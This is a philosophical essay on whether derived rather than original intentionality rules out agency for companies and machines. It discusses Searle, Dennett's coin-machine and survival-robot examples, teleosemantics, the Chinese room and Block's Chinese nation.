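# Derived and original intentionality as an objection to corporate and machine agency

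## Original and derived intentionality, and the argument built on them

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The encyclopedia entry *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the examples of a belief about icebergs and a film about Paris, which have this property, unlike icebergs and Paris themselves. Some philosophers use this property to argue that companies and machines cannot be agents. They hold that a company's plans and a machine's internal states are about things only through the minds of the people who make, run or interpret them, and that a thing that derives all its meaning from people in this way has no beliefs or aims of its own to act on.

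Things outside the mind can also be about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, lists a person's name, a belief about the weather in South Bend, the blue stripe that stands for a river on a map and the needle of a fuel gauge. The name "Zeus" also counts, although Zeus does not exist, because it purports to be about someone. The content of a state or sentence is what it represents, and so what would make it true or satisfy it. Two beliefs can concern the same object and still differ in content. Dennett and Haugeland point out that, if Jones is the Mad Strangler, someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. So anyone who attributes a belief to a company or a machine has to specify the belief's content, not just the object that the company or machine keeps track of.

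The word "intentionality" is misleading because it suggests intentions in particular. Speaks treats an intention to finish an article by the deadline as just one of many mental states that have intentionality, since beliefs and judgements are about things just as much. The term goes back to a Latin verb for aiming or stretching toward something. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century and made intentionality the defining mark of the mental. Maps and fuel gauges are an obvious problem for that claim, because they are about things but are not mental. The usual defence is that their aboutness comes from minds.

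### A thirsty person, a French sentence and a lawn

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle distinguishes the cases with three remarks about thirst. A person who has drunk nothing all day says she is thirsty. A gardener says his lawn is thirsty. A teacher explains that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

The thirsty person has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink, and she has it regardless of what anyone else thinks. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality and holds that humans and certain other animals have it as part of their biology. The teacher is speaking literally, because the French sentence does mean something. But the same sounds might have meant something else, or nothing, and they mean what they do because French speakers use them to express their own states. The sentence's intentionality is real but derived from theirs. The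 lawn has no intentionality, but it is in a condition that would make a person thirsty, and the gardener talks as if it were thirsty. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, a slightly misleading label because he insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at all.

When the subject is companies or machines, it is easy to confuse the derived content that a sentence has with the content we ascribe only figuratively to a lawn. Someone who says that a firm's annual report is about last year's sales ascribes derived content to it, literally and truly. Someone who says that the market is nervous is probably speaking figuratively, as the gardener does about the lawn. It is inconsistent to say that the same state has derived content and that it has no content.

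Searle defends the line between real and as-if intentionality with a reductio. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule *s* = ½*gt*² to get there. If there were no difference between wanting something and behaving as if one wanted it, he argues, everything that obeys a law of nature would have a mind. He makes the same point with a passage from a pharmacology journal that describes the gut as intelligent because it senses the make-up of its contents and adjusts its contractions accordingly. These examples show that regular, responsive behaviour is not enough for real intentionality, but they don't show where the line falls. A philosopher can require far more than stones and guts have without requiring a brain. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of Searle, also finds the charge unfair to Daniel Dennett, who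 anticipated it and denies that anything, including people, has original intentionality.

### Why "original" does not mean "intrinsic"

The term "original" is John Haugeland's. In a passage of *Mind Design II* (1997), reproduced in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes *Robot Intentionality II*, he explains that it just means "not derivative", and adds that if there is any intentionality, some of it must be original, because it can't all be derivative. Speaks defines original intentionality as the kind that other intentional phenomena do not explain. Language is the standard example of derived intentionality. Paul Grice's well-known proposal is that what a speaker means depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience, and what an expression means in a community depends on what its speakers mean by it. Specific versions of the proposal face problems (people also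 use language in thought, with no audience), but Speaks reports wide though not universal agreement that language can be explained in some way by mental states.

"Intrinsic" has several meanings, so it is not simply another name for "original". Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains of an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" for Searle's word and counts three: fixed by lower-level properties, definable in a particular vocabulary, and real, as against figurative or borrowed. Searle acknowledges part of the difficulty. He notes that "intrinsic" ordinarily contrasts with "relational", as when we say that the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only relative to the earth. Some philosophers think content is relational in this sense, because what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. Searle rejects this view,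 but he says that his distinctions do not depend on rejecting it and that he stipulates "intrinsic" to mean the real thing.

That leaves room for states that are original without being intrinsic in the ordinary sense, and several theories in Speaks's survey allow for such states. On one of Fred Dretske's theories, an internal state represents the condition it varied with during a learning period. On Ruth Millikan's, it represents the condition in whose presence its biological function is to occur. Philosophers test such theories on Swampman, an exact double of a living person that comes together by chance. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes a conflict between the intuition that Swampman's states would have content and the best theories that tie content to function, because Swampman has no past in which its states could have acquired a function. Lalor wants a compromise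 on which the states do come to have content. If the stricter theorists are right, however, two beings alike in every internal respect differ in content, so content is not determined solely by what is inside them. The living person's content is still original, because she acquired it through evolution and learning rather than from anyone else's meanings, and evolution has no meanings of its own from which hers could derive.

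Original intentionality need not come from individual creatures. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* (Veit, 2022) discusses Haugeland's 1990 survey, in which one camp finds original intentionality in individual minds, another finds it in social institutions, and a third denies that there is any. A proof that nothing inside a company determines what its states are about would therefore not settle whether their intentionality is original.

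### The objection in steps

Dennett and Haugeland lead up to the objection by degrees. An encyclopedia contains information only as a device for its readers. Load its text into a computer that answers typed questions, and a naive user may think that someone is there, but the system remains a tool, with no goals except the ones its users have given it. A chess computer has the goal of beating its user, and some of its states represent the position on the board. It still seems to be a toy, and its aboutness still seems to come from the people who built it. From there it is a short way to the conclusion that no artefact, however convincing, could be a genuine agent. The two authors call this a "persuasive theme" and deny that it is really an argument. They are right, since a few examples of tools establish nothing about everything that people might build. To make an argument of it, and to bring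 companies in, one would need something like this:

1. An agent acts on beliefs and aims whose content is its own.
2. Content is a thing's own only if it is original. Derived content belongs to someone else, and as-if content does not exist.
3. The states of companies and machines have derived content at most, and in many cases only as-if content.
4. So companies and machines do not act on content of their own, and they are not agents.

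Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, calls this type of reasoning the "hollow shell" strategy. The argument is that however well a thing performs, its performance is a sham because it lacks some further ingredient. This differs from predicting that machines will never perform well enough. Haugeland compares the first claim to saying that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like, and the second to saying that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine. Better machines would refute only the second claim. Similarly, a company's long record of well-coordinated action would not refute the claim that it lacks the further ingredient.

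Step 1 requires that agency depend on whose content it is as well as on what the content does. A critic can deny this. If a firm's records steer what it buys and repairs, and the firm corrects them when they prove false, perhaps it acts on them in every sense that matters, as a traveller acts on a map that someone else drew. The defender will answer that the traveller understands the map. But the argument then depends on understanding, and the defender has to explain why derived content rules that out. For anyone who thinks that nothing has original content, steps 1 and 2 together also prove too much, because they would exclude people as well as firms from the class of agents. The same would follow on the bolder view, which Veit defends, that nothing has content of any kind.

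Step 2 is nearly trivial for as-if content, but it is a substantive claim for derived content because it excludes the possibility that a thing starts with borrowed meanings and makes them its own by using them. People appear to do this. A student picks up the word "inflation" from a textbook, reasons with it badly at first and then better, and ends up with her own opinions about inflation.

Step 3 needs an argument that any content these states have comes only from other minds. This can seem obvious for computers, because marks in a machine do not select their own interpretation. Haugeland imagines finding a device that prints strings such as "=5=1÷", which is gibberish in ordinary notation. Under one reassignment of its fifteen symbols, the string reads 9 ÷ 9 = 8. Under another, it reads 1 + 1 = 2, and the rest of the sample output also comes out true. There are more than a trillion possible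 reassignments, and most yield rubbish. Haugeland concludes that, because people do not choose which reading works, the successful one reflects a real relation between the symbols and the numbers. A defender of step 3 can reasonably reply that the device still means nothing by its symbols, but the example is a problem for the blunt version of the step, which holds that a computer's symbols mean whatever people say they mean.

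Haugeland suggests that original intentionality depends on a thing's structure and dispositions in relation to its environment. A book does not respond to its text, which is one reason nobody attributes the opinions in it to the book. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them in response to counter-evidence, and it would be hard to say whose they were if not the robot's. Searle ties intentionality to the powers of brains and does not accept behaviour as the test.

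### Causal and constitutive dependence

The claim that content "comes from" other minds is ambiguous. A thing's states depend causally on other minds if those minds once made or shaped the thing. They depend constitutively on other minds if what the states mean consists in what those minds now think, accept or intend.

A child depends causally on her parents, who brought her into the world, taught her to talk and passed on their views about religion and football. But if she believes that the dog is in the garden, her belief is about the dog, and her parents cannot make it about the cat by agreeing that it is. The meaning of the French sentence, however, depends on how people use it. If all French speakers began to use "j'ai grand soif" for hunger, it would mean hunger, even though its sound and spelling had not changed.

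This suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether a thing's content would change if people now interpreted it differently while the thing itself, its history and its surroundings stayed the same. The fuel gauge gives a mixed result. If every driver agreed to read the dial backwards, the needle at "full" would mean an empty tank. But the needle would still vary with the petrol, and on some of the theories that Speaks lists, content consists in that kind of variation.

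The objection needs constitutive dependence, because if causal dependence were enough to make content derived, no one would have beliefs of their own. In *Mind Design II*, Haugeland points out that being artefacts is only one way in which sentences differ from people. A person also relies on her beliefs in deciding what to do, and so has reason to care whether they are true, whereas a sentence does nothing with its meaning. He suspects that this active engagement has more to do with original intentionality than natural or artificial origin does. If he is right, the fact that people built a machine or founded a company is not by itself a reason to call its content derived.

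A defender can still begin from the causal fact if he adds a premise. The most likely premise is that a state's content depends on its function, and that the parts of a manufactured thing have whatever functions its designers intended. The content would then come from the designers' minds, even if they did their work decades ago and have since forgotten it. But this assumes that designers settle the function permanently, which is doubtful when a device acquires a use they never foresaw. Constitutive dependence is initially more plausible for companies, since a company exists only as long as people accept that it does. Whether the content of its beliefs depends on acceptance in the same way is a separate question.

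The first four examples show how far each case depends on other minds: a vending machine, the Chinese room and the related Chinese nation, a company that exists by declaration, and a court whose verdict none of its judges accepts. The next three test where content might come from instead: a parliament compared with a standards bureau, a community of speakers, and a trained language model.

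## Dennett's vending machine and survival robot

Daniel Dennett agrees that a simple machine's content depends on the people around it, but he argues that human content is derived too. He first made the argument in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) and retold it at length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The 1987 essay's main passages appear in extracts from Rutgers University.

### The two-bitser

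Dennett describes a soft-drink machine, made in the United States, that contains a coin tester. When a customer inserts a genuine quarter, the tester normally enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. He calls the tester a two-bitser because a quarter is "two bits" in American slang. It is natural to say that Q means "this is a genuine US quarter". Dennett puts "means" in scare quotes because he starts from his opponents' assumption that such a device has no real intentionality.

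The device sometimes mistakenly goes into Q for a slug (a worthless metal disc) or rejects a good quarter. These mistakes follow from the laws of physics as directly as its successes do. If objects of some kind K have the right weight and size, they will put the device into Q as reliably as quarters will. If such objects become common, the owners will pay for a more sensitive detector, and then somebody will make better slugs. At some point extra precision costs more than the fraud it prevents. However sensitive the detector is, something other than a quarter will be able to trigger Q.

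The causes of Q can't explain why it means "quarter" and not "quarter or K", because objects of both kinds cause it. If Q meant whatever triggered it, the device could never be wrong, since Q would be about every slug it accepted. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Dennett's solution for the coin machine is that its designers, owners and users settle what Q means where the physical facts don't. Because they want quarters, accepting a slug is an error.

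He then ships the two-bitser to Panama. A coin dealer had told him that American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and that standard vending machines could not tell the two apart. In a Panamanian drinks machine, the two-bitser still goes into the same physical state for the same objects. But its new owners want quarter-balboas, so a US quarter is now a slug, just as a quarter-balboa was in the United States. Moving the device has changed which coins it accepts by mistake and what Q means, although its internal workings are the same.

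The machine does not have to be moved for the meaning of Q to change. If an owner in Texas wanted to collect quarter-balboas, he could change the notice on the front of the machine, and accepting the next US quarter would then be a mistake. This is constitutive dependence, because what Q means consists partly in what people now want from the device.

The two-bitser depends on the people who use it now, who need not be its designers. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett argues that an inventor is just another user of the invention, with no final say over what it is for. An obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a boat mooring, whatever its engineers intended. New users may not have anything very definite in mind, and may simply fall into the habit of relying on a device.

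### Between two jobs

Nothing in how the two-bitser works can show when Q changes its meaning. Suppose the device has a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and nobody resets it for the move to Panama. When the first Panamanian customer inserts a quarter-balboa, the counter advances to 1,435,793. The mechanism can't show whether the device has correctly detected a quarter-balboa or mistaken one for a US quarter. The running total might suggest that it is still counting quarters, but a device made to order for the Panamanian government could have exactly the same mechanism.

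Dennett thinks the answer depends on whether anyone selected the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the new owners did, its first acceptance is correct, even though they forgot about the counter. If the device reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although people there may come to rely on it and so give it the new function. No particular number of coins marks the change. An engineer could examine the device on arrival and list the jobs it would do well, and "quarter-balboa here now" would be one of many things Q could mean. Until the device has one of those jobs, Q doesn't mean any of them.

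In the 1987 essay, Dennett holds that when the evidence supports two accounts of a thing's function equally well, there is no further fact about its function, not even an undiscoverable one, and so none about its meaning. Few people will mind if a coin slot's states are indeterminate, but he also applies this rule to animals and people, which is controversial.

Frogs catch flies using a visual mechanism that responds to small dark spots moving across the retina. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett imagines that scientists save an endangered species of frog by keeping it in a zoo with no flies, where the keepers launch food pellets past the frogs. The frogs snap at the pellets and thrive. Those worse at detecting them eat less and leave fewer offspring, so after some generations natural selection has favoured pellet detection. By then it would be odd to insist that the signal from the frogs'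 eyes still means flies, but there was no first frog for which it meant pellets. Their wild ancestors would also have snapped at pellets if any had come past.

For the human case, the 1987 essay describes a tribe with a word, "glug", for an invisible explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane, but when visitors show them acetylene, they call it glug too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane and right if it means gaseous hydrocarbon. They know so little chemistry that nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either reading. Hilary Putnam had argued that such words refer to natural kinds even when speakers do not know what distinguishes the kind, but this doesn't settle which one "glug" means, because methane and gaseous hydrocarbon are presumably both natural kinds. After a chemistry lesson, the tribe would have to choose, but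 Dennett sees no reason to think the choice would reveal what they had meant all along.

He seems to be right about "glug", but the indeterminacy is narrow. The word definitely does not mean water, and nobody would conclude that the tribe has no beliefs about the gas. Human concepts can also lack exact content, so an opponent of corporate or machine agency needs to do more than point out that the function of a firm's policy or a machine's state does not settle its exact content.

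### A robot to guard a sleeper

A coin slot is much simpler than anything people seriously propose as an agent, but Dennett's other example is a more complex machine, a robot. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over four hundred years, and the sleeper can't expect distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation would be cheaper, but it could not move if someone decided to build a road through it. So the sleeper builds a giant robot around the capsule, with sensors to find energy and detect danger. Dennett compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

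Other people have had the same idea, and their robots, some of which are parasites, compete for the same energy. The sleeper's robot has to estimate quickly when to cooperate and when to flee, with no foolproof way of telling friends from enemies. Nobody is awake to advise it, so it has to derive new goals from its circumstances and its ultimate goal of preserving the sleeper. These new goals may lead it into projects that last a century and do the sleeper no good. Another robot might persuade it to put some other mission first.

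If artefacts can have only derived content, all the robot's states still get their meaning from the sleeper, however far the robot strays. Dennett calls this position client centrism. He then appeals to Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot look for food or avoid predators, but natural selection has favoured bodies that do, and those bodies pass the genes on. If the robot's content belongs to the sleeper because the robot exists to preserve the sleeper, then by the same reasoning human content belongs to the genes, and the genes rather than people would be the "Unmeant Meaners".

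A client centrist can accept that conclusion, or give up client centrism and allow that a sufficiently sophisticated artefact has real intentionality. Dennett recommends giving it up. He holds that the meaning the robot found in its world would be exactly as real as the meaning people find in theirs. He still says that human intentionality is derived, but he doesn't think "derived" implies "unreal" or "someone else's". People can use experience and culture to pursue ends that have little to do with their genes, and the robot can similarly outgrow the sleeper's plans. He wrote in 1987 that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, because what the items mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

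If this is correct, either step 2 of the objection, which counts only original content as a thing's own, is false, or people have no content of their own either. Dennett's argument would then block only the attempt to exclude all companies and machines because their content is derived. It wouldn't show that any existing company or machine is an agent. The two-bitser certainly isn't one, and Dennett attributes real intentionality to the robot because it engages richly with its surroundings and is skilled at protecting and controlling itself. A company or machine would need something comparable.

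In a 1994 *Postscript* to the essay, Dennett wrote that he was at first dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed the claim about survival machines as too radical, because he considered the biology behind it uncontroversial. Even if the biology is uncontroversial, most of the philosophical dispute is about what follows from it.

One difficulty is that the robot depends on the sleeper causally, while the two-bitser depends on its owners constitutively. Suppose the sleeper dies after a century and the robot fails to notice. The states of its fuel sensors would still be about fuel, and it would still use them to decide where to go. The sleeper could not have changed what those states meant by dreaming that they were about something else. Dennett claims that human meanings are just as derived as those of two-bitsers and frogs, but the comparison with the robot shows only that a thing can owe its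 existence and first goals to something else and still have content that nobody else controls. That is enough to undermine client centrism, but it leaves open whether human meanings are derived in the way a two-bitser's are.

### What natural selection can lend

Defenders of Searle reply that the comparison between the sleeper and the genes fails because the sleeper has a mind. Natural selection and genes have no intentions, they argue, so people cannot derive content from them, and whatever content people's thoughts have is original.

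Dennett's response depends on his general account of what it takes to have beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one reasons from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it is designed to do, so one can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that to be a believer in the fullest sense is just to behave in ways that can be predicted reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance.

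Dennett takes the same stance towards evolution. A biologist who asks why a bird lays four eggs assumes there is a good reason, and works out why three would be too few and five too many. He thinks we reason the same way when we ask why John turned down a party invitation. If intentionality requires only successful interpretation of this kind, then natural selection has intentionality that it can pass on.

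The argument about genes presupposes Dennett's view of intentionality, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that intentionality requires more, and it can't settle the dispute with Searle. Even readers who accept the intentional stance may doubt that natural selection passes much intentionality on to us. A biologist may find a reason for the number of eggs, but a person's belief that there is milk in the fridge is not a copy of anything natural selection "thinks" about milk. In *On the Evolution of Intentionality as Seen from the Intentional Stance* (1994), Foss turns Dennett's phrase against him and argues that we are the unmeant meaners.

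Searle also denies that natural selection supplies functions. Dennett's 1993 review of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* quotes Searle's claim that the heart has no functions beyond its various causal relations. On Searle's view, when we speak of the heart's function, we pick out the effects that we value. Dennett objects that this makes aeroplane wings really for flying but not eagles' wings, so a biologist who calls eagles' wings adaptations for flight is no closer to the truth than one who calls them display racks for feathers. This objection is not entirely fair, because Searle can accept the causal claim that eagles have wings because flight helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, and object only to the word "for". But a theory of content could then appeal to that causal history without using the word.

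Basing the objection on where machines come from raises a more serious problem. If a mindless process gave people original content, why couldn't a process guided by minds give it to a machine? Two robots could be identical even though engineers built one and the other evolved through millions of years of competition among machines that copy themselves. It would be strange if the engineers' robot had no content of its own merely because the engineers had been thinking about what they were doing.

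Searle can consistently answer that neither robot has intentionality unless it has whatever powers enable brains to produce consciousness. But this changes the objection, which now rests on machines and companies lacking consciousness. It no longer matters that people make the machines and run the companies. If the objection succeeds, it excludes both from agency whatever their history, unless they turn out to be conscious.

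Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, criticises Dennett on biological grounds. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he did not drip coffee on it that morning, but its colour is not "derived" from that. So even if natural selection helps to explain human intentionality, it doesn't follow that human intentionality is derived. Nanay thinks that derivation requires a maker's design to be sufficient to explain what the thing is supposed to do. A corkscrew meets this condition, because someone designed it, or others of its type, to open bottles.

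A heart's function is harder to explain. Natural selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, so the explanation works only if the person's own organ is of the same type as theirs. Nanay argues that no account of types works. If hearts are defined as the organs whose function is to pump blood, the explanation is circular, because function is what it was meant to explain. Shape can't define the type either, since a malformed heart is still a heart and a fish's heart differs a good deal from a mammal's. Common descent is too broad, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common genetic origin but aren't the same type of trait. One could count only recent ancestors, but how recent depends on when natural selection began to favour a different use, so this account also relies on function. Nanay concludes that computers have derived intentionality in a sense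 in which people do not, although he adds that this doesn't show that computers cannot think.

The argument would damage more than Dennett's position, because many other philosophers also explain biological functions by selection. They could reply that we can say an organ exists because earlier members of the same line of copies pumped blood, without first classifying them all as hearts. If this works, selection does explain functions, but Nanay's point about the shirt still holds. Explaining where a function came from is not yet a reason to call the resulting content borrowed.

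### Selection and learning as sources of original content

According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on the function for which the state, or the mechanism that produces it, was selected. Defenders of this theory agree with Dennett that history matters, but they think the right history can give a state content that is original and mostly determinate.

The coin machine shows why they appeal to selection as well as causes. Fred Dretske points out that a compass needle indicates magnetic north because of a causal relation that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. The course notes *Robot Intentionality IV*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, present this as a weak form of original intentionality. By the same standard, the machine's state Q indicates a disc of a certain weight and size, however the machine's owners interpret it. But Q indicates a good slug just as well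 as it indicates a quarter, so the causal relation alone doesn't make Q mistaken when a slug triggers it.

Suppose that nobody designs the detectors. An automatic process copies the ones in the machines that take in the most spendable money, with small random variations, and scraps the rest. After many rounds, most of the surviving detectors respond to quarters. Some slugs still put them into Q, but only quarters helped detectors get copied. On a theory like Ruth Millikan's, Q therefore means that there is a quarter in the slot, and a slug that triggers Q causes an error. Nobody's intention to detect quarters is part of this explanation. Quarters are money only as long as people accept them, but that is a fact about what Q represents. A child's belief about a banknote is also about something that depends on other people, and it is still the child's belief.

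Dretske's theory gives a similar role to learning. A single machine with an adjustable detector might change its settings whenever the bank rejects a coin, until Q occurs almost only for quarters and comes to control the release of drinks for that reason. Q would then represent quarters because of what it indicated while the machine was learning. Dennett reports Dretske's comment that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when first made. A new two-bitser would have only the content that people gave it, even if it was physically identical to a machine that had learned.

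Dennett doubts that learning can make so much difference if the result is the same. He asks how much contact with the world would turn derived content into original content, and suspects there is no answer. In his view, the ability to respond flexibly to new circumstances matters more than any particular history, and recent learning matters mainly as a symptom of that ability. The disagreement would affect how to treat a copy of a machine that had learned. Dennett could credit the copy with content from the start. Dretske's remark suggests that the copy would have to acquire content through its own learning. Lalor requires only that the structures involved persist for a causal reason that gives them a function, a condition some copies might meet immediately.

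Suppose one of the detectors that developed without a designer ends up in Panama by accident. Its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa is an error, because US quarters are the reason detectors like it exist. If the process goes on copying detectors in Panama, quarter-balboas will gradually become the reason instead. There may be no exact date when the content changes, but this does not make the earlier content indeterminate. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan traces her disagreement with Dennett to the question of which stance is more basic. He thinks the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance, so for him every claim about natural design involves some freedom of interpretation. Millikan puts the design stance first and thinks that what selection or learning has favoured is mostly determinate.

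Philosophers still disagree about how much indeterminacy there is. The flies that fed the frogs' ancestors were small, dark, moving and nutritious all at once, so it is unclear whether natural selection favoured the detection of flies, of food, or of small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor regards this as a fatal weakness of evolutionary theories. Millikan's theory seems to favour food, because snapping at a dark speck does a frog no good unless it can eat the speck, but other answers are possible. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about theories of this kind, relays a secondhand report that philosophers at Rutgers generally think nobody properly solved the disjunction problem, but argues that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made important progress. It would be rash to treat teleosemantics as established, but it at least has a reasonable answer to the question about slugs.

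If it is true, a defender of the objection can keep step 2, because people have original content. But step 3, that companies and machines never do, then depends on their histories. The ordinary two-bitser lacks original content because its function comes from people's purposes. A machine that has learned might have it, and so might an organisation that kept certain procedures because they worked. The later cases cover whether a parliament, a standards bureau or a trained language model has the right kind of history.

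### Beisecker's defence of the distinction

David Beisecker, whom Nanay lists among Dennett's critics, defends original intentionality from a position much closer to Dennett's own. He admires Dennett's case for the possibility of machine minds and thinks Dennett has beaten his opponents rhetorically, but he thinks Dennett was too quick to dismiss original intentionality as a myth. Dennett uses thermostats and frogs to argue that there is no tenable distinction between how they represent the world and how people do. Beisecker replies that the notion of original intentionality, properly clarified, distinguishes grades of mentality, and that an account of the mind like Dennett's can and should include it.

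The two-bitser and the survival robot suggest one way to draw such a distinction. When the two-bitser accepts a slug, the owner loses money and may buy a better detector, but the device carries on as before. When the robot mistakes a parasite for an ally, it loses energy, and if it survives it can become more careful about allies. The difference is that the robot's errors affect what it does next, which is close to Haugeland's suggestion that original intentionality has to do with active engagement. The change from one kind of system to the other may well be gradual, and Dennett's question about the 1,435,793rd coin shows that some cases are unclear, but there is still a difference between the clear cases.

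This distinction would not serve the original purpose of the objection, because it doesn't separate artefacts from organisms. The two-bitser and the robot are both artefacts but fall on different sides of it. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich discusses the idea that agency can also be original or derived, starting from the fact that a machine has a design specification. On the present proposal, the specification would not settle the matter, since both of Dennett's machines have one. The important question would be whether a company or machine detects and corrects its own mistakes or leaves that to the people who use it.

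## The Chinese room and the Chinese nation

Nothing in a coin tester understands money, but an organisation consists partly of people, who understand a great deal, so it is harder to say whether any of the understanding belongs to the organisation itself. Two thought experiments bear on this question because they use people as the parts of a machine. In John Searle's Chinese room, one man does the work of a computer, and in Ned Block's Chinese nation, the population of China does the work of a brain. Both describe people who follow rules and produce something that perhaps none of them understands, though neither philosopher was writing about organisations.

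### One man and a rule book

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. His example was a type of program, developed by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with general information about restaurants can answer that he didn't.

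Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write such good ones, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

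The same people give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well. He knows what the English stories are about. In Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle thinks machines can think, because people are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denies only that anything could think just because it runs a certain program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion about programs from a broader one that Searle also draws, that minds must result from biological processes. The thought experiment supports the narrow conclusion much better than the broader one.

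According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

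Some defenders say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

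The answer about memorising assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does, which is doubtful as a general rule about content. Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, discuss a visual illusion in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. A person who has measured the lines knows they are equal, but it makes sense to say that her visual system still represents them as unequal. Similarly, fluent English speakers probably have states that carry information about the language's grammar, although they couldn't explain the rules. These states fall far short of understanding Chinese, but they suggest that a part of a person can represent something the person does not believe, so the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in him has content.

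Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but reject his premise that manipulating symbols can never be enough for meaning. They think he assumes what he needs to prove. They compare him to a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetic forces can't produce any. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for anyone to see them. The comparison shows that we shouldn't rely on how the room strikes us when we know so little about what meaning consists in. It doesn't show that symbol manipulation produces meaning, and the Churchlands themselves doubted that the rule-based programs of the time would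 lead to thinking machines.

The room is an especially poor test of aboutness because nothing in it has any contact with hamburgers. Many theories that allow machines to have content would deny it to this one. Searle also imagines himself inside a robot with a camera and motors. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states. On theories like Dretske's or Millikan's, however, no part of a thing needs to know what its states represent. Activity in a frog's optic nerve can represent a fly, though the nerve knows nothing about flies. Searle has shown that the man's thoughts are not about what is in front of the camera. His critics can accept this and still insist that some of the robot's states are.

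### A nation doing the work of a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block attacks functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. He illustrates a simple version with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If the machine is in state S1 and receives a dime, it releases a Coke and stays in S1. If it receives a nickel, it releases nothing and goes into S2. In S2, another nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. For this purpose, these rules fully define S1 and S2, and any mechanism that follows them has those states. No functionalist thinks that the machine wants anything. But on this version of the theory, a far longer table of such rules describes a person, and each of her mental states is one of the states in the table.

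Block then imagines a human body with a hollow head full of little men. Lights show which sensory nerves are active, buttons operate the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man carries out one line of the table. One of them waits until the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". None of them needs to be clever, but together they make the body behave exactly as the person would.

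In the larger version, the government of China agrees to take part for an hour. A billion people replace the little men, two-way radios connect them to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state in place of the card. For that hour the system has the same functional organisation as a human being, so according to functionalism it also has the same mental states. Block doubts that it has any mental states, and especially that it has feelings such as pain.

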